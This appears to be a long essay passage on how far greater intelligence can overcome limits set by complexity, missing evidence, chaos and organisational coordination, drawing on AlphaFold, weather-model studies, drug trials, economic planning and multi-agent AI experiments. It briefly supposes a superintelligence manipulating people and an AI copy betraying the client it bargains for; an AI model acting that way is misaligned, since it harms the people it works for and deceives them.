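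### Protein folding after AlphaFold

Naam listed protein folding among the problems that had remained hard despite decades of faster computers. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 1998 computer scientists proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in a highly simplified model that places the amino acids on a grid and distinguishes them only by whether they avoid water.

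In 2020 the AI company DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in a competition to predict protein structures that experimenters had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with nearly three ångströms for the next best method. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

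AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape without calculating the energy of every possible shape. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over decades. It also compares each protein with related ones from other species, because amino acids that tend to change together during evolution are often in contact.

AlphaFold's success shows that an NP-hard problem may still be tractable in the cases that occur in nature. Many proteins fold in a fraction of a second, so they must have an efficient route to the right shape, and evolution rarely preserved chains without one. AlphaFold also relied on evidence from known protein structures and related sequences. A more intelligent program without that evidence might have done much worse, so AlphaFold's success is not purely a victory of intelligence over complexity.

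AlphaFold 2 solved only part of what people mean by protein folding. It predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it, and it usually gives one shape even for a protein that switches between several. In DeepMind's 2021 predictions for human proteins, the program rated only about 58 per cent of amino acid positions as confident, partly because some stretches have no fixed shape. It is also less reliable for proteins with few known relatives. Knowing a protein's shape does not reveal how a drug will behave in the body, which was another of Naam's examples.

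### When a small advantage is enough

Gwern objects to the third step because complexity classes ignore how fast a particular solver works. Two solvers may face the same growth in difficulty even though one is thousands of times faster or has thousands of times more hardware. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, adds that any limit on solving NP-hard problems plausibly applies to human brains too. To outdo people, machines would need only imperfect methods that are better than the ones people inherited from evolution.

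Even a slightly better method can have large effects in a competition. Gwern compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882 with Komodo, a 2016 program rated 3358. Neither can calculate perfect play, but the standard rating formula still gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent per game. If there are no draws, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time.

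This is a good answer to the fourth step where rewards depend on beating someone. It is weaker for problems such as disease, where being slightly ahead may bring no extra reward. A new drug that saves 1 per cent more patients than the old one is worth having, but nothing multiplies that advantage. Gwern replies to the fifth step that small gains can accumulate. An advantage that grows by 1 per cent a year doubles in about 70 years, but only if each gain makes the next one possible.

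He also compares animals' brains. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and although he expects each added neuron to contribute less than the one before, human intelligence has transformed the planet. Diminishing returns can therefore still have enormous consequences. But elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans and haven't had a comparable effect, so the consequences depend on much more than the amount of computation.

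### What stays hard

The argument holds up best where a solver needs an exact answer and cannot choose an easier problem. In cryptography, designers deliberately make the problem hard. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a computer making a trillion guesses per second would take an average of five billion billion years to find the right one. Adding ten bits to the key would offset a thousandfold increase in the computer's speed. An approximate answer doesn't help, because a key with one wrong bit does not decrypt the message.

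Encryption is an uncertain limit on intelligence because nobody has proved that the codes in everyday use are hard to break. A better mathematician might find a shortcut, and a large quantum computer could break several common codes. A more intelligent attacker might also read messages without breaking the code. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs, tapped cables between data centres and stole keys.

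Exact optimisation also remains hard. Most of the 44 years of processor time in the Korean project went into proving that no shorter route existed. Machines have beaten the best human chess players for decades, but nobody knows whether White can force a win from the opening position. This hardly matters for most practical purposes, because a delivery driver loses nothing by using the shortest route without a proof that it is the shortest.

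Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every case correctly, however much time and memory it has. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that determining whether a given program will eventually stop is one such problem. Suppose someone had a checker that always gave the right answer. They could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops otherwise. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

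Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops, and no increase in intelligence will change this. But people can easily tell that some programs stop and that others run forever, and greater intelligence might settle harder cases. For example, a program could test the odd numbers in turn and stop at the first that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as the even number 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3. Mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether such an odd number exists, and a sufficiently good mathematician may yet find out.

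## What stays unknown however intelligent the solver is?

However intelligent someone is, they can only guess what a stranger ate for breakfast until they get some evidence of it. Mathematicians, by contrast, don't need any more evidence about the world to find out whether an odd number can equal the sum of its smaller divisors, though nobody knows the answer.

### Thinking cannot add evidence

The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states this limit exactly. Let X be the thing someone wants to know, Y the evidence about it, and Z whatever they work out from Y. If X affects Z only through Y, then

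I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The conclusion Z can contain no more information about X than the evidence did.

Suppose a coin lands out of sight, and a witness with poor eyesight reports the result correctly nine times in ten. The toss has one bit of uncertainty, and the report removes about 0.53 bits of it. A detective can study the report for a year and will still be right only 90 per cent of the time. If the report comes over a bad telephone line that reverses one message in ten, it removes only 0.32 bits, and the detective is right 82 per cent of the time. More evidence would help. If three such witnesses report directly and err independently, the detective can go with the majority and be right 97 per cent of the time.

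The inequality applies to all the evidence together, so Y must include whatever the solver already knew about X. Software that sharpens a blurred photograph of a number plate can use prior information about the shapes of digits. But if the blur has made a 3 and an 8 identical, the software has to guess, and the crisp 8 it produces looks like evidence even though it is a guess.

A question may stay unanswered because the information is lost, as when the only copy of a letter burns and everyone who read it dies. In other cases nobody has gathered the information yet, as with two drugs that no one has compared. Sometimes people have gathered it but no one person has all of it, which is an organisational problem. The information may also be present in evidence that nobody has managed to interpret, such as a message in an unbroken code. Greater intelligence helps directly with interpretation.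 It can also help people decide what to measure, but it can't replace the measurement.

It is often hard to tell which of these applies. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 carbonized a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum, and many fell apart when people tried to unroll them. The text inside the unopened scrolls seemed lost for a long time. In early 2024, a team won a prize for reading more than 2,000 characters from X-ray scans of a still-rolled scroll, using machine learning to detect the ink.

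Mutual information also doesn't account for how much computation it takes to work something out. The product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, so by this measure anyone who has the product already has full information about them. In practice, they would learn a great deal from being told the primes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and by that measure computation can create information. AlphaFold's computation produced useful information in this sense, although the program depended on structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring.

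### Why small errors ruin long forecasts

One simple rule is to multiply a number between 0 and 1 by ten, drop everything before the decimal point, and repeat. Starting from 0.314159, this gives 0.14159, then 0.4159. Someone who has measured the starting number to six decimal places loses one of them at each step, and after six steps knows nothing about the current number. The rule involves no chance, but no amount of intelligence will reveal the seventh decimal place from that measurement.

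A system is chaotic if small errors in its starting state grow exponentially, as they do here. The time for which a forecast remains useful is then

t = T × log₂(Δ / ε)

where ε is the error in the first measurement, Δ is the largest error that the forecaster can accept, and T is the time in which errors double. If better instruments make ε a million times smaller, t increases by T × log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 doubling times. Another millionfold improvement adds only another 20.

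How long that is depends on the system. Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory guarantees that weather forecasts will eventually fail but doesn't give the rate. Meteorologists first estimated the rate by running simple computer models of the atmosphere twice from slightly different starting states. A 1966 estimate was that errors double in five days, so 20 doublings would add 100 days. In some more recent models errors double in about a day, so the same improvement would add less than three weeks.

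The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere may have a fixed forecast horizon that no measurement can extend, because errors in small eddies double much faster than errors in large weather systems. His conclusion is more pessimistic than the formula, under which a forecaster with a good enough measurement can predict any distance into the future.

For example, suppose an error takes eight days to spread from weather systems 1,000 kilometres across to systems 2,000 kilometres across, four days to spread from 500 kilometres to 1,000, two days from 250 to 500, and so on. An error that begins at 500 kilometres ruins the forecast for the 2,000-kilometre systems in 12 days. One that begins at 250 kilometres takes 14 days, and one at 125 takes 15. However small the scale at which the error begins, it always takes less than 16 days. Using a simple model, Lorenz calculated that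 forecasters could predict individual cumulus clouds about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead, and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

Lorenz's result depends on small motions having enough energy. If energy falls off too steeply as motions get smaller, there is no fixed horizon, and better measurements can keep extending the forecast. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that meteorologists widely accept the theory but not the model behind it, mainly because Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow while emphasising one particular distribution of energy. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) argues that interactions among many parts can make large-scale motion more predictable. The fixed horizon is therefore a well-supported hypothesis about the atmosphere rather than a theorem like the data-processing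 inequality.

### A low ceiling on prediction

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and so could predict the future with certainty. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to argue that no such intelligence is possible, even with unlimited memory and computing power. They distinguish two kinds of task at which nobody could do much better than people: those that people already do almost perfectly, such as playing noughts and crosses, and those that are too hard for anyone to do well, such as predicting a chaotic system far ahead.

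Better instruments cannot raise this ceiling indefinitely, because quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can measure an atom's position and motion together. An error the width of an atom grows to a metre after only about 33 doublings. Heninger and Johnson add that individual neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but they consider it an open question whether whole brains do too. If so, some human behaviour would be unpredictable in principle, and a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over long periods.

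They accept that much remains predictable. Anyone can predict that July in Madrid will be hotter than January, even though nobody can forecast the temperature there on a particular day three years from now. In simple chaotic systems the long-run statistics are stable, and a more intelligent solver might find patterns in them that people have missed. In other systems the statistics change unpredictably. How much the limit on prediction matters therefore depends on what someone is trying to do. It matters less to an insurer who needs to know how often floods happen than to a family who needs to know the weather on the afternoon of an outdoor wedding.

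The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped produce the first computer weather forecasts, had a bolder answer: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces these words to the physicist Freeman Dyson's recollection of a talk at Princeton around 1950, so the wording may not be exact.

The idea makes sense for small systems. Nobody can predict which way a broom stood on its handle will fall, but a juggler can balance it on one hand for minutes. The juggler doesn't need a long forecast, because each glance at the broom replaces the old information before the errors have grown. In the simplest case, this takes about one new bit of information each time the error would otherwise have doubled. Instability also helps in one respect, because a small early push has a large effect. In 1990, physicists used this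 to keep a chaotically swaying magnetic ribbon in a regular motion by making tiny adjustments to a magnetic field.

Controlling the weather would be much harder. By Ashby's law, the controllers would need an enormous variety of responses, because disturbances arise everywhere in the atmosphere at once. They would also have to know what each intervention would do. If Lorenz was right about the forecast horizon, they could not prevent a storm a month ahead, because countless other small disturbances would have changed the weather by then. They might still steer the weather a few days at a time. Instead of a long forecast, von Neumann's answer therefore requires constant measurement and enough ways to act, and a solver that lacks either can't make up for it by being more intelligent.

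### A forecast that already knew the future

Recent AI weather models have put the two-week limit in question. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned from decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead, and it makes longer forecasts by feeding its predictions back in as inputs. Vonich and Hakim (2026) used it in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* to test how long a forecast could stay accurate from the best possible starting state.

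They chose 732 start times, two for each day of 2020, and took the initial starting states from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They compared each forecast with the weather ERA5 recorded next, calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, and adjusted the numbers slightly to reduce it. They repeated this many times, first with two-day forecasts and then with gradually longer ones.

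The adjustments reduced the error ten days ahead by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of the start times, Vonich and Hakim fitted 32 days of weather. The resulting hindcasts (forecasts of past weather) predicted the large-scale pattern about five kilometres up well enough for practical use for 27.5 days, by the usual standard, and showed statistically significant skill for 33 days. Earlier studies had suggested that cutting starting errors to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days.

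No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjusted starting states contained information from the weeks that followed. In the same way, someone who watches the decimal game for 30 steps can work out the first 30 decimal places of the starting number and then "predict" all 30 steps. Vonich and Hakim say they have no method for finding such states in real time. When they added only the average of their adjustments to the normal starting states, the error fell by 1 or 2 per cent.

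The result is still surprising because GraphCast is not a perfect model. A perfect model would give a perfect forecast from the true starting state, but the version of GraphCast that Vonich and Hakim used divides the world into cells about 110 kilometres wide at the equator, so it leaves out clouds and small storms. According to Lorenz, these missing motions should push the real weather away from any such forecast within about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather less than meteorologists had thought.

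The adjustments may instead have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Huawei's Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. Four days ahead, the adjustments reduced GraphCast's error by 62 per cent but Pangu-Weather's by only 21 per cent, and some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, so the comparison probably understates how well the states transfer between models.

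Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), makes the alternative explanation more likely. This time they left the starting states alone and adjusted the model. They kept GraphCast's original parameters fixed and added a correction to them, calculated from about 90,000 new parameters, roughly 1/400 as many as GraphCast has. The correction reduced the ten-day error by about as much as changing the starting state had. We therefore can't tell from a large improvement whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

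Vonich and Hakim then allowed both kinds of adjustment but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. With this restriction, the new starting states alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent instead of 79, while the benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14 per cent to 21. When they let the model's correction vary from day to day, the model fitted the weather even more closely, but some of the fit may have been an accident of having so many numbers to adjust. They are now less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer natural limit.

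Real forecasts several weeks ahead have improved in a different way, by predicting less. Ocean temperatures and other slow influences on the weather stay predictable after individual storms no longer are. According to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), this distinction is central to any skill beyond about 14 days. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to forecast only the slowly varying part of the weather. It did about as well as the leading European physics-based system and beat it on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

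*Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes using one AI model to generate over 10,000 years of synthetic climate data, then training a second model on that data to make long-range forecasts in a single step. In controlled tests, the second model nearly matched the first. The data-processing inequality suggests a result like this, because the synthetic data contains no new evidence about the atmosphere. It does put what the first model had learned into a form the second could use.

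### Do AI weather models miss the butterfly effect?

Meteorologists check whether a model reproduces Lorenz's rapid growth of small errors, the butterfly effect in its strong sense, by running the same forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions. In physics-based models, the smallest differences grow fastest at first, so making them even smaller extends the forecast very little. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that in AI models differences generally grow at the same moderate rate whatever their size. The AI models are still chaotic, but they behave like the decimal game, in which every improvement in measurement lets one predict further ahead.

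Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. A network of the same design trained on all the variables, sampled at short intervals, developed something like the butterfly effect, and its forecasts were about seven times worse.

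They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for only 2.0. The comparison is weakened because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, and each can add an error. But in the artificial system, networks that took short steps without access to the fast variables did not develop a butterfly effect, so the number of steps probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

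*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Differences between the forecasts spread to larger scales, as they should, but the models had difficulty reproducing the fast early growth at small scales. All the AI forecasts started on a single date in June 2021, so results might differ under other conditions.

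If these findings are right, AI models forecast well partly because they learn the average effect of small motions without following each one. This is an effective way to manage complexity, but it has drawbacks. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes that were absent from their training data. The 33-day result is also weaker evidence about the atmosphere, since GraphCast might be easy to steer for a month because it lacks the process that Lorenz thought would make this impossible.

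### How much can anyone infer from a falling apple?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that people extract very little of the information they already have. In his 2008 story "That Alien Message", people receive a signal at one bit per second. After 16,384 bits it begins to repeat with small differences, from which they start to work out that it encodes a picture. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* summarises his thesis that Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists, but still very inefficiently in an absolute sense.

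Yudkowsky's most famous example is a superintelligence that watches webcam video of a falling apple. He claims that by the third frame it would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis, though perhaps not the leading one. The computational physicist and blogger titotal considers this claim wrong or at least misleading.

Three frames give three positions, and from these the superintelligence can calculate one acceleration. To learn from the apple that gravity weakens with height, it would have to detect a change of about three parts in ten million in the pull over a one-metre fall. The difference between Newton's theory and Einstein's is even smaller, roughly a billionth near the Earth's surface. A webcam that locates the apple to the nearest thousandth of the picture can't show either effect. If the superintelligence initially favoured Newton's theory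 because it was simpler, the apple would give it no reason to change its mind.

Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would think of relativity, so this doesn't refute him. A solver can list any number of hypotheses without evidence, and the data-processing inequality limits only how well it can tell which of them is true. The rest of the picture would also contain some information, such as how light falls on the grass, but most of the millions of bits in a video frame have nothing to do with gravity.

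The history of relativity partly supports both sides. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Einstein first explained this correctly in 1915, so for more than fifty years physicists had evidence that a better theorist might have used. Yet Le Verrier needed more than a century of observations to detect the discrepancy, and physicists needed an eclipse in 1919 to test Einstein's prediction that the Sun would bend starlight.

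### Why some answers need a trial

Medical researchers often don't know how a drug will affect people, and the most reliable way to find out is to give it to some of them. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients die within five years on the standard treatment, and a new drug would reduce this to 8 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers need about 3,200 patients in each group and have to follow them for five years.

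Even an intelligent solver can't always avoid the wait for a trial by studying existing medical records. If doctors give the new drug mainly to their sickest patients, it will look worse than it is. The solver can correct for this if the records show how sick everyone was. If they don't, a harmful drug given to healthy patients and a useful drug given to sick ones may leave identical records. In a trial, researchers assign the treatments at random, so the groups differ only by chance in everything else. A simulation of patients can't replace a trial if it is based on the same records.

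Another way to save time is to measure something that changes sooner than survival, but a treatment can improve that measure and still increase deaths. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide after heart attacks because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were associated with later deaths. A large American trial then compared the drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats had responded well to treatment. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

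Someone who understood the heart far better might have predicted from what was already known that the drugs would kill people. A more intelligent solver should at least have been less confident that a steadier heartbeat meant a longer life. But to know how often the drugs would kill, someone had to collect evidence that the doctors did not have.

Intelligence can greatly reduce the number of trials needed, because some trials are much more informative than others. A yes-or-no trial provides one bit of information if both results are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits on average if the researcher is already 99 per cent sure of the result. In Ashby's best case, 20 perfectly reliable yes-or-no results pick out the correct explanation from a million, but a researcher who chooses trials poorly could need hundreds of thousands.

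The researchers can sometimes run the trials at the same time. If they number the million explanations in binary and can design a trial for each of the 20 digits, they can run all 20 at once. But if the trials measure whether patients survive for five years, they still take five years.

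## Would greater intelligence remove the limits of organisations?

The twelve households with the leaking roof know what is wrong and how to mend it, so better reasoning or more evidence would not help them much. They struggle to act together. Larger organisations do too, because communication takes time, useful knowledge is scattered or hard to put into words, and people want different things. Greater intelligence could make communication much faster and bring some of the scattered knowledge together. It would help least with conflicts of interest, which can persist even when everyone understands the situation perfectly.

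### How communication costs grow

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why adding programmers to a late project can make it later. The newcomers need training, and everyone has more colleagues to consult. If each of n people has to coordinate separately with every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 channels between them. Expanding a team from 10 people to 50 therefore increases the number of channels from 45 to 1,225.

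Suppose each pair of people in a team needs to talk for half an hour a week. In a team of ten, each person spends 4.5 hours of a 40-hour week talking, which leaves the team 355 hours for everything else. In a team of 50, each person talks for 24.5 hours, and the team has 775 hours left, little more than twice as many. A team of 40 would have more left, 820 hours. In a team of 81, talking would take up everyone's full 40 hours.

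This is a problem of complexity in the broad sense, because people have to talk when the parts of their work interact. If the work is nearly decomposable, the staff can be divided in the same way. Five teams of ten, whose leaders also talk to one another, need 235 channels, compared with 1,225 if all fifty people talk to one another. Greater intelligence can help someone find such a division. It can also let one person do the work of several, which removes the channels those people would have needed between them.

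Hierarchies save experts' time as well. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano analysed organisations in which workers handle the common problems and pass the rest up to someone more knowledgeable. Suppose each worker on a telephone helpline gets one problem an hour and can solve 80 per cent of them, and an expert needs 15 minutes for each of the rest. Twenty workers then pass up four problems an hour, which fills the expert's time. If the workers learned to solve 90 per cent of problems, or the expert needed half as long for each, one expert could support 40 workers.

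An AI model that answers routine questions could let scarce experts support much more work. But if it lets each worker take on twice as many problems, and the same share of them still needs an expert, the expert's queue will grow.

### The planning debate

Easy communication doesn't help much when people don't know what to ask or can't explain what they know. Economists have argued about this problem for a century, mostly in debates over whether a government could plan a whole economy.

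In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist government could not plan an economy rationally. A railway, for example, can go through a mountain or around it. The tunnel needs more engineers and explosives, while the detour needs more land and steel. A company can compare the two routes by adding up prices. But if the state owns all the land and steel and nobody trades them, they have no market prices, and the planner has no common unit for comparing the routes.

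Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that nobody could give a planner all the relevant facts. Many are local and short-lived. For example, a haulier may know that a lorry will return half empty on Thursday. Prices let people use such facts without anyone having to collect them. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

Oskar Lange, a socialist economist, proposed in 1936 that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up. Three decades later, he thought computers had made trial and error unnecessary. Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine*, which is hostile to his view, quotes his reply to Hayek that a computer would solve the equations for prices in less than a second and that the market was "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

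Much of the arithmetic is manageable. Suppose an economy has ten million products, and each needs 100 others as inputs. A computer can work out everything needed to produce a given list of final goods by adding the inputs for those goods, then the inputs for those inputs, and so on. Each round takes about a billion multiplications, and a few dozen rounds are usually enough, so an ordinary computer could finish in minutes. Choosing among different ways to make each product would take much longer. But someone also has to supply a billion accurate quantities, and factory managers have a reason to understate what they can produce if the planner will use their answers to set production targets.

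In the early 1970s, Chile's socialist government worked on a computer system to help run its state-owned factories. The 1973 coup ended the project before anyone could learn how well it would work.

AI has reopened the debate because it can do more than solve equations. Acemoglu (2023) suggested that it may have changed the conditions on which Hayek's argument rests. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI can record skills and local knowledge that previously stayed in people's heads, and that it lets whoever is in charge process far more information. Because decisions are best made where the knowledge is, they expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find the early evidence largely consistent with this. They also warn that economic centralisation can lead to political centralisation and give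 people less reason to invest in their own skills.

Zou, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI substantially strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, such as in logistics, but maintains that Hayek's argument survives. *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational*, a working note, gives one reason, arguing that some of the information comes into existence only through the market. A family may not know how much extra rent it would pay for a garden until it has to choose between two flats. If so, the limit is informational, and a more intelligent planner can't find the answer in any existing record. The planner could still estimate it from what similar families chose, but that is harder for a product nobody has yet sold.

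A reader points out in a comment on the Cosmos Institute's blog that arguments like these explain why a society won't become completely centrally planned, but don't rule out one far more centralised than ours. Large companies already plan internally on an enormous scale while buying and selling at market prices.

### A deal that rational people miss

Two of the twelve households are negotiating the sale of a parking space. The owner would accept anything above £4,000 and the neighbour would pay up to £6,000, so both would gain from a sale at £5,000. But neither knows the other's limit, only that it is equally likely to be any amount from £0 to £10,000. They agree to each write down a price and, if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, to trade halfway between the two.

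Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out in 1983 how perfectly rational people could behave in this situation. In their best-known solution, the seller asks for two thirds of his limit plus £2,500, and the buyer offers two thirds of hers plus £833. The seller therefore asks for £5,167, the buyer offers £4,833, and there is no sale. Neither has made a mistake, because given the other's strategy, each would do worse on average with any other. Buyers and sellers who follow these strategies trade only when the buyer's limit is at least £2,500 above the seller's, so they miss about 44 per cent of the deals that would benefit both.

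Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the same year that, in situations like this, no bargaining rules can make every worthwhile deal happen without an outside subsidy. Giving both limits to a trusted computer wouldn't help, since each household would have a reason to mislead it too. Two honest people who stated their limits and split the difference would have done better than these expert bargainers.

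The parking space involves two people and one price, so complexity is not what prevents the sale. More evidence might help, such as a written offer from another buyer. Greater intelligence can sometimes help by suggesting a better arrangement. For the roof, each household could sign a contract that takes effect only if all twelve sign, so nobody risks paying alone. But the last household might then refuse to sign unless the others covered its share, and a cleverer household would be more likely to think of this.

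### The case for governing with AI

*The Human Governance Problem* (Atreides, 2023) begins its optimistic case with the difficulty of running a modern government. The United States' tariff schedule is 4,334 pages long, and single bills in Congress often approach or exceed 1,000 pages. Atreides believes even a moderately sized city is too complex for people to manage well. Officials who can't follow everything rely on mental shortcuts, and the rules meant to correct those shortcuts complicate the system further. Governments can hire consultants, but consultants have the same mental limits and may care mainly about their fees. Specialists cope by studying narrower subjects in more depth, but much is lost when they explain their conclusions to one another.

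Atreides expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to overcome these limits because, unlike a person, it could keep enlarging its own mind. It could examine a whole system of government at once, check the evidence for bias, and design simpler laws with fewer loopholes. Atreides wants it to advise governments while people continue to make the decisions. Two such systems could also share their knowledge directly, without losing any of it, and so help governments that badly misunderstand each other to negotiate. (Atreides's own laboratory was preparing systems of this kind, so the paper is not a disinterested assessment.)

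The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied similar reasoning to companies in 2025, arguing that a fully automated firm could copy its best workers, including its managers, and combine what the copies learned. If thousands of copies shared one memory and one set of goals, none would need a briefing, hide a mistake to protect its career or compete for promotion. Communication through Brooks's channels would then take almost no time or effort, knowledge would no longer be scattered, and conflicts of interest inside the firm would disappear.

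This argument is persuasive about some of the problems. Copying a trained worker is far cheaper than training a new one, and much office politics does come from people pursuing their careers. But a copy with access to a shared memory still has to work out which parts of it matter. If 1,000 copies each write 100 pages of notes a day, each copy would have to read 100,000 pages a day to know everything. Otherwise, something has to decide which copies need which notes, and this is a large part of managers' work now.

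Copies with the same memory can also have different goals. A company may tell one copy to release a product by Friday and another to stop any release that might be unsafe. If two copies bargain over the parking space for different households, they face the same difficulty as the households, unless one of them betrays its client.

Some of Atreides's examples involve conflicting interests more than complexity. In 1922, American states agreed to divide 15 million acre-feet of water a year from the Colorado River, which carries less than that on average. Noticing the problem requires only comparing two numbers. E. C. LaRue, a government hydrologist, warned in the 1920s that the river could not supply that much, but a generous estimate of its flow made it easier for the states to agree.

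Atreides also observes that large corporations are expert at finding tax loopholes, and predicts an economic crisis wherever small firms get equally good advice before governments close the loopholes. A more intelligent adviser could certainly find them. But Atreides blames lobbyists for distorting American policy, and legislators who depend on lobbyists may prefer to leave the loopholes open.

### Teams of AI agents

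Researchers can now test some of these claims with AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. In others, they debated, reported to a coordinator, or did both. Each team had the same total reasoning budget as a single agent. The table shows how the teams' success rates changed relative to the single agent's on five kinds of task.

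| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

Across all 260 combinations of model, team and task, the average effect of using a team was −0.3 per cent, but the effect varied widely between tasks. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read the news about regulation while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, however, each step depends on the last. A single agent can make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. One team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes only one step, and another to check supplies that every agent could already see. The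 team then used much of its budget on messages.

Single agents took about 7 turns per task. Teams that used debate or a coordinator took 26 to 28, and teams that used both took 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of turns grows roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, not far below the square in Brooks's formula. However, the curve mixes teams organised in different ways, so it may reflect their organisation as much as their size. In a separate test with up to nine agents, one model did best in a team of seven, while a more capable model did best in a smaller team.

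Teams of AI agents tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This pattern held up best in the statistical checks. It suggests that people will have less reason to use teams of models as individual models improve. Greater intelligence would then reduce the need for coordination without making coordination much easier.

The agents in most of the teams were copies of one model with a common goal, yet coordination still used substantial resources, so shared goals are not enough to remove the burdens of an organisation. But the agents exchanged ordinary text and did not share a memory, so the experiment doesn't test the most optimistic version of the claim. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models which passed their internal states directly to one another might behave differently. The fixed budget also put teams at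 a disadvantage, since one advantage of copies is that a company can pay for more of them. But extra copies may add little. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have attributed the limits of larger groups to repeated work and a lack of diversity, as well as to the effort of coordination.

### More code than people can review

Software companies provide evidence about what happens when AI speeds up one part of an organisation. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, that each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of its developers and found that the company reached the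 target in the tenth month. The average for active developers rose from 21 pull requests a month to 44. A cautious estimate, based on comparing the same developers before and after they started using AI, is that AI raised output by about 46 per cent, though the developers chose when to start.

Another engineer normally reads a pull request before it becomes part of the product. The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to read. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

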